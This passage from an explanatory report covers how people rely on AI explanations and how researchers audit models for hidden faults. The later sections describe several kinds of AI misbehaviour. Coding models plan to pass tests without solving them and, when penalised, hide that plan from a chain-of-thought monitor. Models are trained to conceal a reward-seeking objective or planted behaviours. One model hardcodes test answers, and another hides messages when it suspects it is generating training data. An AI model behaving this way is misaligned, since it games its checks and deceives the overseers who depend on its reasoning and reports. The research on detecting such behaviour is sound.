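| Format | Model alone | Radiologists' gain, in percentage points | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
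|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% right | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 65% right in first place, 80% anywhere on the list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% right | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Only step-by-step reasoning clearly improved the radiologists' performance compared with working without advice. Their performance was also 7.2 points higher with it than with the plain diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2), but this difference was no longer significant at the 5 percent level after adjusting for their experience and other characteristics.

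Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice and correct the model's errors. LMU Munich's press release about the experiment, *Medical diagnoses* (2026), makes the same claim. The last column supports it only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed about 30 percent of wrong diagnoses when the model gave step-by-step reasoning, and about the same share when it gave little or no reasoning.

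The gain over a plain diagnosis seems to come mainly from cases where the model was right. The plain version was correct for 15 of the 20 patients, and radiologists followed 81 to 90 percent of those diagnoses, giving about 12 to 13.5 correct answers. The step-by-step version was correct for 16 patients, and radiologists followed 91 to 94 percent of those diagnoses, giving about 14.5 to 15. The difference is at least one patient in 20, which accounts for at least 5 points of the 7.2-point gain.

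Part of that difference comes from better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also changed its diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, in both diagnosis and explanation. Radiologists got 77.6 percent of these cases right without advice, 89.6 percent with a plain diagnosis, 94.0 percent with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8 percent with the list. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Spitzer and colleagues object that this comparison drops the cases where advice mattered most, and step-by-step reasoning still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for the correctness of the advice. The experiment can't settle the matter, because each format was wrong about only a handful of patients.

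Radiologists also followed GPT-4's correct diagnoses at least as often when the step-by-step explanation contained an error (94.0 percent) as when it didn't (90.8 percent). Either they recognised the diagnosis without needing the steps, or they didn't check the steps closely. GPT-4 on its own was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so they could have improved their accuracy just by agreeing with it more often.

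### Other readers of written reasoning

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that written reasoning did not improve people's accuracy when they judged how tutors praised students. Good praise mentions something specific the student did, so "good job" doesn't count. The 95 participants, about half of them trained tutors, saw GPT-4's verdicts either alone or with written reasoning, highlighted words or both. The verdicts were right in 80 percent of the tasks.

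The reasoning made people accept more wrong verdicts. Among the tutors, the share they accepted rose from 66 percent with the verdict alone to 75 percent with the reasoning. Participants also took about 10 to 12 seconds per task with the reasoning, compared with 6 or 7 without it. As with the beer reviews, they could read the whole text themselves, so the reasoning may have added little.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a larger experiment in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used software that diagnoses skin conditions. For laypeople, explanations from a language model gave the largest improvement in accuracy when the diagnosis was right, about 13 percent. But persuasive explanations made them trust the diagnosis whether or not it was right. This effect was much weaker,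 but still present, in people with clinical training. *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, from the trade outlet HospiMedica, likewise attributes most of the non-experts' improvement to deference to the software.

People may also not read an explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had people predict whether university students would drop out. Participants first made their own prediction, then saw the software's suggestion, usually with an explanation of which facts mattered, and then chose again. In one task, the experimenters hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in the explanation, and 87 percent of those tested missed it.

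That figure probably exaggerates how little people read. The hidden instruction came with the easiest task, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the software agreed. Spillner and colleagues also consider it too well hidden. Across all tasks, people spent only a little over half as long on their second decision when the software agreed with them. They saw lists of important facts rather than a language model's reasoning, but a doctor who already agrees with a chatbot has just as little reason to study its argument, so neither will catch a mistake they have both made.

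### Sources compared with arguments

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared model-written explanations with source passages as aids to fact-checking. They gave 80 online workers 20 claims each, written to be hard to check, such as one about the number of spacecraft that have visited Neptune. One group saw only the claims. Three other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages per claim, an explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages, or both. A fifth group saw two explanations for each claim, one arguing that it was true and one that it was false.

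On average, people judged 74 percent of the claims correctly with the explanation, 73 percent with the passages and 59 percent without help. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and about two and a half minutes with the passages. But the results differed greatly between claims for which GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation reached the right verdict and claims for which it did not.

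| What people saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |

People judged claims less accurately with a wrong explanation than with no help. Showing them arguments for both sides prevented much of this loss in accuracy, but they then had to decide which argument to believe, and GPT-3.5 could write a convincing case for a false claim. For example, it supported a claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins by asserting that he did, when he actually ranked fifth.

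People who saw both the explanation and the passages took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they apparently read the passages. But when the explanation was wrong, they judged 43 percent of claims correctly, compared with 54 percent for people who saw only the passages. The size of that gap is uncertain because each group had just 16 people.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with 308 participants and newer models. They chose yes-or-no questions that most people get wrong, many based on surprising facts about the body or the world. Every participant saw both right and wrong answers, some with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

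| What came with the answer | Accuracy when the answer was right | Accuracy when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources helped people reject wrong answers, while explanations made them accept more answers, both right and wrong. But people opened a source in only 22 to 28 percent of cases, and when shown sources without explanations, they still accepted 68 percent of the wrong answers. Some people judged answers partly by whether they had links. In comments, 29 people said they had rejected an answer because it had no sources, and 45 because a source contradicted it.

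The researchers examined the links used in the experiment and found that all were real and relevant, and that they tended to be accurate. But Kim and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate citations and ChatGPT invented medical references. A person who treats a link as a sign of quality without opening it would not notice either problem.

Whether explanations or sources work better depends partly on how often the model is right. In Kim and colleagues' results, people given only an explanation scored 4.8 points higher than people given only sources when the model's answer was right, and 14.6 points lower when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way at any level of model accuracy, they would get more answers right overall with explanations once the model was right more than about 75 percent of the time. The same calculation for Si and colleagues'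 passages gives about 70 percent. Today's best models may well exceed both figures on questions like these. A company that measures only average accuracy would then prefer explanations without sources, even though its users would catch fewer of the remaining errors.

Readers sometimes found errors in the argument itself. For the question about Brazil, one wrong explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people accepted fewer of those answers than of wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so something else about those questions may have caused part of the difference. In Si and colleagues' study, too, people who rejected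 a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. Better-written explanations may contain fewer contradictions, which would remove one of the few cues that readers use.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried this on school mathematics problems. They found that training a model only to get the right answer, with no reward for clarity, could make its written solutions harder for people to check.

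Their alternative used a large model to write solutions and a much smaller one to judge them. The large model was rewarded in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that the small model accepted, and in a "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that it accepted. The researchers then retrained the small model on both kinds of solution and repeated the process, which made the small model harder to mislead.

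People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful solutions as training went on, although only the small model had taken part in the training. But they got worse at judging the sneaky ones, whose errors had become harder to spot. A clear solution is therefore good evidence only if the reader has reason to think the model was trying to be helpful. The method also relied on problems with known answers, which a new legal question doesn't have.

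### Visible reasoning as evidence of how a model reached its answer

Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer. Unlike an argument written afterwards, this reasoning can affect the answer, because the model uses the text it has already written to produce the next word. The reasoning may still leave things out, since much of the calculation inside the network never appears as text. Some companies also show users a summary instead of the full reasoning.

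Researchers test faithfulness by changing something that should affect the answer and then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified those answers with reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern.

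Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested newer models that reason at length before answering. The researchers added a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, it did in 25 percent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek's R1. Both models are now old, and a model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. Models may depend more on their written steps when a problem is too hard to solve without them.

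Written reasoning can reveal a fault even when it is incomplete. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to monitor the reasoning of another that was writing software. The monitor caught many cases in which the reasoning included a plan to pass the tests without solving the problem, far more than a monitor that was given only the finished work.

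A plan to cheat in a model's written reasoning is strong evidence of cheating, but the absence of such a plan is weak evidence of honesty. Baker and colleagues also tried penalising the programming model whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning.

Monitorability is how well someone can predict or detect a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from what it writes and does. It is a weaker standard than faithfulness, because the reasoning can omit a great deal as long as it contains the signs the monitor needs. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. A monitor that worked well on one model may therefore miss more in the next, so an organisation that relies on reading a model's reasoning has to repeat its tests with every new version.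 It could also examine the model's internal activity, which doesn't depend on what the model writes.

### Proofs that software can check

A model's mathematical answer can be checked regardless of how the model reached it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not made public. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

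An author using Lean writes the theorem in its formal language and then supplies the proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof, however persuasive the accompanying manuscript. An author can leave a gap or add an unproven assumption, but readers can check for both by having Lean list the assumptions behind the theorem.

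Whoever writes a formal proof takes on almost all of the effort. Without one, a specialist has to follow the argument line by line, and a single false step may be hard to find among many pages of correct ones. Checking hundreds of manuscripts this way is a great deal of work for a few people.

Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to decide whether that statement means what the author intended. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, as 11 and 13 do. Suppose someone translates it as "for infinitely many primes p, there is a different prime q such that q − p is at most 2", and forgets to require that q be larger than p. If p is 101, q can be 3, because 3 − 101 is −98, which is less than 2. The same q works for every prime p above 3, so the statement follows easily from the infinitude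 of primes. Lean would accept a proof of this statement even though it would establish nothing about twin primes.

This mistake is easy to see in a one-line statement, but a statement in advanced mathematics may depend on dozens of definitions, and an error in any of them can change its meaning. The reader also has to compare the formal statement with the theorem in the manuscript, which may be stronger than what Lean has checked. Checking a statement and its definitions is usually far less work than checking the whole proof, but it takes someone who knows the field.

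Formal proofs can also help outside pure mathematics, with the same limit. A bank could prove that its lending software follows the written rules for every possible application, but it would still have to test those rules against what borrowers repaid.

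## Looking for faults inside a model

Developers and specialist evaluators often need to know whether a model has learned something false or unwanted, and no single output can show this. Suppose a hospital trains software to estimate children's bone age from hand X-rays, and most X-rays of the youngest children happen to carry a printed hospital tag. The software may learn to rely on the tag, much as the image-recognition system mentioned earlier identified horses by a copyright tag.

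Heatmaps might help a developer find this fault, even though they did little for the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that heatmaps highlight the tag on 30 percent of tagged X-rays if the software relies on it and on 10 percent if it doesn't. A doctor who sees one highlighted tag can't conclude much. A developer who looks at 200 tagged X-rays would expect about 60 highlighted tags in the first case and 20 in the second, and chance almost never produces a difference that large.

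The developer can also run experiments, which a doctor with a patient waiting cannot do. If she suspects the tag, she can paste it onto X-rays of teenagers and count how many the software now classifies as young children. She can also remove the tags from the training images and retrain the software.

### Does the heatmap depend on the model?

A heatmap can show what a model has learned only if a different model would produce a different heatmap. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of image classifiers (the numbers a network learns in training) with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. Fully randomizing a network erases what it learned, so its heatmaps should then look very different from the originals.

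In a second test, researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of the wrong labels. On new images, such a network does no better than guessing. If its heatmaps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, they can't be showing how images relate to those labels.

The simplest method they tested, the gradient, measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so it has to change when the weights change. The gradient passed both tests, as did GradCAM. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any trained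 model. A developer could easily mistake a crisp outline of a bird for evidence that the network had learned to recognise birds.

Some other methods multiply the gradient by the brightness of the pixel. An invented image with four pixels shows why their heatmaps can mislead.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained model | 3 | −2 | 4 | −1 |
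| Heatmap, trained model | 0 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Gradient, random model | −1 | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Heatmap, random model | 0 | 0 | −3 | 2 |

The black pixels have a value of zero with any model, so both heatmaps highlight the bright shape. The heatmaps differ only in the signs and sizes of their values, and a viewer who notices just the shape will miss that. In the experiments, the outline of the object also stayed visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized much of the network.

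*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) repeated the weight test on chest X-ray models, and this time Guided Backprop passed. A heatmap counted as changed if it was less similar to the original than randomly paired heatmaps from the same method were to each other. The result therefore depends on the images, the network and the threshold, so developers have to run the test on their own models. Even if a method passes, its heatmaps can change with the model and still highlight the wrong thing.

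### Suspected and unsuspected faults

To test whether explanations reveal faults, researchers need models with known faults. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made such models by adding a misleading signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In the bone-age task, they put the tag on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

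The researchers confirmed each fault by adding the signal to images the model had assigned to another class and counting how many switched to the class linked to that signal. A model counted as faulty if more than 85 percent switched, and as normal if fewer than 10 percent did for every signal and class.

The table shows how closely heatmaps of tagged X-rays matched an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. Identical heatmaps score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0.

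| Heatmap method | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the model did not. A developer who saw only a heatmap from a model that didn't rely on the tag might spend weeks repairing a fault that doesn't exist. Guided Backprop, which failed the 2018 tests, matched the ideal heatmap best but also gave the strongest false alarm. None of the methods worked reliably for the blurred background.

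A developer who already suspects the tag doesn't need a heatmap. She can get a clearer answer by pasting the tag onto other X-rays, as the researchers did to confirm the fault. The heatmap would be most valuable if it pointed to a fault nobody had thought of.

The researchers tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had read beforehand that the model might rely on a misleading signal. The table gives median ratings.

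| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept tests were a little more cautious about the faulty model, but their median rating was still in the middle of the scale. Only people who had both the warning and the concept test clearly rejected it. TCAV measures how strongly a model's output depends on a concept that the user chooses, such as "hospital tag", so it can confirm a suspicion only if someone already has one.

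*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different measure and concluded, more favourably, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown faults. Both results can be right, because an explanation may differ measurably between a faulty and a normal model without a person noticing, especially if she has no normal model for comparison.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Heatmaps suit faults that can be traced to part of the input, such as reliance on a tag in the corner of an image. A language model's tendency to flatter people can't be located this way, so researchers also examine the network's intermediate values, called activations. Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of activations. The individual numbers usually don't correspond to anything a person would recognise.

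A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features, which researchers hope will be easier to recognise. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes the usual form of an SAE.

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer. Each token gives a list h of d numbers.
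2. An encoder turns h into a list z of m feature strengths. Usually m is much larger than d, which makes the dictionary of features overcomplete.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original list from the features: ĥ = b + Dz. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and b is a fixed starting point.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the average loss as small as possible:

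loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, is a penalty that grows as the SAE uses more or stronger features. Some SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. One such SAE, in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), had about 512,000 features and used 64 for each token.

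This invented example has two activations and three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The penalty is the sum of the strengths, b is zero and λ is 0.1. For one token, h is (1.2, 1.7).

| Feature strengths | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.7, 0 | (1.2, 1.7) | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0, 0, 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

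The first option is a perfect reconstruction, but the second has a lower loss because it uses one feature instead of two. If the third feature is active mostly in text about insurance, a researcher can look at a single number instead of a mixture.

The SAE's features come without names, so researchers collect texts that strongly activate a feature and often ask a language model what these texts have in common. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the resulting label as a hypothesis. A label such as "insurance" should predict which new texts activate the feature, including difficult cases such as a text about product warranties. Information may be present even when the feature for it is inactive, because the SAE may have split it among several features.

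A feature with an accurate label may still play no part in the model's output. To test this, a researcher can change the feature's strength and see what the model does. If z′ is the changed list of strengths, the new activations are:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Switching off the third feature in the example leaves (0, 0.1), where 0.1 is the part of h that the SAE did not reconstruct. If the researcher used the SAE's reconstruction instead of h, she would delete that part too, and couldn't tell which change had affected the model. Even a careful edit can mislead her, because it can change the model's answer through a route the model did not use before. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which this happened.

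### Randomization tests for sparse autoencoders

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of the 2018 heatmap tests to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, training SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the feature labels and reconstructions were similar in quality to those for trained models. A feature that is active on the word "insurance" may therefore reflect the input text rather than anything the network has learned.

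In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but randomized parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), either the directions of its features or the pattern of when they were active. These partly randomized SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

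Trained SAEs may still have captured something real, but these scores can't establish that, so a developer choosing an SAE needs to see whether it helps with her task.

### Comparing autoencoders with probes

Reading activations with a linear probe takes much less work. A developer collects texts with and without some property, records the model's activations on each text, and fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups. This sum is the same kind of formula as a credit scorecard, with activations in place of income and missed payments.

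In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on ordinary activations with probes on SAE features, using 113 sets of texts. One task was to recognise front-page headlines. For the SAE probes, they chose the features whose average strength differed most between the two groups of texts, usually 16 or 128, and fitted a weighted sum of those features.

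They expected SAE features to help most when the data were poor, so they also tested probes with few examples, very unequal groups, some wrong labels, or new texts that differed from the training texts. On average, SAE probes did worse than ordinary ones in all four cases.

The study also tested whether developers would benefit from adding SAE probes to the methods they choose from. For each task, the developer would pick the method that did best on a validation set. With plenty of good data, that was the SAE probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including it as an option slightly lowered the average result on new examples.

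Readable labels helped Kantamneni and colleagues diagnose one of their probes. It was supposed to detect the phrase "living room" but did badly when the researchers changed the language of the text. One of its eight features was labeled "mentions of living rooms", while another concerned scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the probe's AUC by 0.024. The same method made another probe worse, because that task needed all eight features.

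SAEs also seemed promising for finding misleading patterns and labelling errors in datasets, but simpler methods achieved similar results. However, the comparison covers only properties that the researchers chose in advance. A probe needs labelled examples, so a developer can't train one for a fault she hasn't thought of. An SAE produces thousands of features without anyone specifying what to look for, which Lamsiyah and colleagues consider useful for exploration.

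### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a fault in a language model. They trained the model to do whatever it believed the automated scoring in its training would reward, even if users wouldn't want it, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

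The three successful teams had the model's weights and its training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), unusual prompts and searches of the training data, so it is unclear how much the SAEs contributed. With only four teams, skill or luck may also explain part of the difference.

Guo and colleagues built a smaller test to measure what SAE features add. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. A judge read a prompt and the text one of the models generated from it, then decided whether that model was toxic. In some versions, the judge also saw descriptions of the one to five most important SAE features.

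The features improved accuracy by at most 4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 3 to 5), when the judge saw five of them. One or two features made no difference. Guo and colleagues calculated that an ideal reasoner could have got almost all the useful information from three features, so the judge had more information than it used.

The judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B, used in place of a person. Its instructions began by telling it that it was a security analyst only when it was given features, so some of the 4 points may come from that difference.

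An auditor would also have an easier task than this judge, because she could read many texts from the same model. If a judge is right 60 percent of the time about a single text and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote over 101 texts would be right about 98 percent of the time, without any SAE. This calculation fails if the judge keeps making the same mistake, such as treating every swear word as a sign of toxic training.

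### Auditing tools on 56 models

Human teams are expensive, and a team can't repeat a search once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

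The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most versions it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses each time. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues raw text, from many varied prompts | 58.0% |
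| Model writes the user's next message, from many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Model has to begin its reply with given words, from many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. In each, a second language model wrote the varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the advantage disappeared, partly because the agent often didn't use the tool.

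Tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had only the milder training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

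SAEs helped little on average but sometimes made a large difference. One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI, and the agent found this by chatting in only 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, it saw active features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects and succeeded in 8 runs. Two of the tools with varied prompts succeeded in 15.

Another model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't find the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is hard to come up with the right hypothesis but easy to check it. The people who rated the dog-breed classifier had the same difficulty coming up with the right hypothesis.

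Another approach is to train a model to report what it has learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) does this with an addition to the model's weights. Its agent succeeded in 59 percent of AuditBench runs, compared with 44 percent for the best tool that reads or changes internals. The paper reports 53 percent for the next-best tool overall, which uses simple prompting, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 percent for it, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

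### When the model's own explanation is wrong

A tool that reads a model's internals can appear useful only because nobody asked the model the right question. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, designed a test to rule this out. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models also learned to state their real rule, others to state a false one, and the rest had no training in explaining themselves.

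An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. Asking the model for its reasons worked at least as well as any internal tool when the answer gave the model's real rule. When the answer gave a false rule or none, gradient-based attributions improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

Attributions therefore helped an investigator trying to work out a general rule, although they had helped decision-makers little with single cases. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the gradients tracked which facts drove the decision. The other tools mostly reflected which facts were in the input and their values, which the agent could already read.

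They also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let Y be the model's next decision, W the tool's output and K everything the investigator already knows, including the model's explanation and the new input. Then:

best accuracy with W − best accuracy without W ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | K))

I(Y; W | K) measures how much information the tool's output adds to what the investigator already knows about the decision. If it is zero, even a perfect investigator gains nothing from the tool. If it is 0.005 nats, she can gain at most 5 percentage points.

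The models in *Pando* were small and their rules simple, so the gains may differ for a large model with a vaguer fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested models with biases planted in their clinical decisions. All three internal tools helped an agent find racial bias, but steering the model's activations made the agent worse at finding age bias.

### Faults that nobody planted

Researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model further on a narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this changes a small part of the model's activations in ways that can be easy to read. Faults that arise in ordinary training may be harder to detect in the activations.

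Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied faults of that kind. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B read a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min) and answered that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. After an AI agent renamed the inputs to a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused most of the mistakes.

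The agent ran 5 to 15 such experiments on each unexpected behaviour, at a total cost of about $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues then asked other agents to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use an SAE or one of two tools that describe a model's activations in words.

None of the three tools improved the predictions. Their output almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's output explicitly identified that part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, likewise reports that current internal tools don't clearly help AI agents that investigate models.

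The test is narrow. The agents could read activations but not change them, since changing them would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. They also started from a behaviour someone had already noticed, whereas an auditor may be looking for one that hasn't appeared yet.

Editing prompts is easy and gives a direct answer, but it can't start until the fault shows up. One of the AuditBench models inserted hidden messages about the welfare of AI systems into its output, but only when its input suggested that it was generating training data. If a trigger like this occurs in one of every 100,000 prompts, a developer who tries 20,000 random prompts has about an 82 percent chance of missing it. An SAE run on the same prompts may miss it too, because the relevant features may stay inactive without the trigger. A search of the training data could find the examples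 that taught the model this behaviour, even if nobody has triggered it, but outside auditors often don't have the data.

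## Reasons given to the person affected

Someone refused a loan can't examine the model's activations or training data, but she may be the only one who can tell that a missed payment on her record isn't hers, or that the bank left out something relevant, such as a better-paid job she starts next month. To check either, she needs to know which facts the bank used.

When a bank tells an applicant that it rejected her because of a missed payment, she can use that reason in three ways. If the missed payment belongs to someone else, she can have the error corrected. If the record is right, she can contest the rule, for instance by arguing that one payment missed during a hospital stay shouldn't outweigh ten years of regular ones. Or she can accept the rule and change her situation before she applies again. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell,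 2017) similarly proposes that explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what they could change to get a different one.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation, the smallest change that would have reversed a decision, can be written as a formula:

x* = argmin d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the applicant's facts, x′ an altered version of them, f the model and y′ the outcome she wanted. The distance d measures how far the altered facts are from the real ones, and argmin gives the altered version with the smallest distance.

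Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by doubling their income in thousands of pounds and subtracting 30 for each missed payment. It lends to anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant who earns £40,000 and has missed one payment scores 80 − 30 = 50, so the bank refuses her a loan.

| Change | New score | What she could do |
|---|---|---|
| Income of £45,000 instead of £40,000 | 90 − 30 = 60 | Earn £5,000 more |
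| No missed payment | 80 − 0 = 80 | Have the payment removed, if the record is wrong |

Both explanations are correct, and which change is smaller depends on how the bank measures distance. If it counts income in thousands, the income has to change by 5 and the missed payments by 1, so removing the missed payment is the smaller change. If it counts income in tens of thousands, the income has to change by only 0.5, so changing the income is the smaller change, even though the applicant and the model are the same.

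Which reason the bank gives an applicant affects what she can check. If the bank mentions only her income, she won't learn that her record contains a missed payment, so she can't discover that it isn't hers. If the bank mentions only the missed payment and the record is right, she won't learn that a pay rise would be enough for approval.

The bank chooses which counterfactuals to give, because it runs the model. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different ones, chosen partly by whether the person can change the facts they mention. They leave open how to measure the distance between a counterfactual and the person's actual situation. A bank that mentioned only changeable facts would leave out some of the most useful grounds for a challenge. An applicant can't act on "You would have got the loan if you had been ten years older", but that explanation is valuable to someone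 who suspects age discrimination.

Sometimes a realistic counterfactual has to change several facts at once. An applicant with the same income and two missed payments scores 20. She would score 50 with one fewer missed payment, 30 if she earned £5,000 more, and 60 with both changes.

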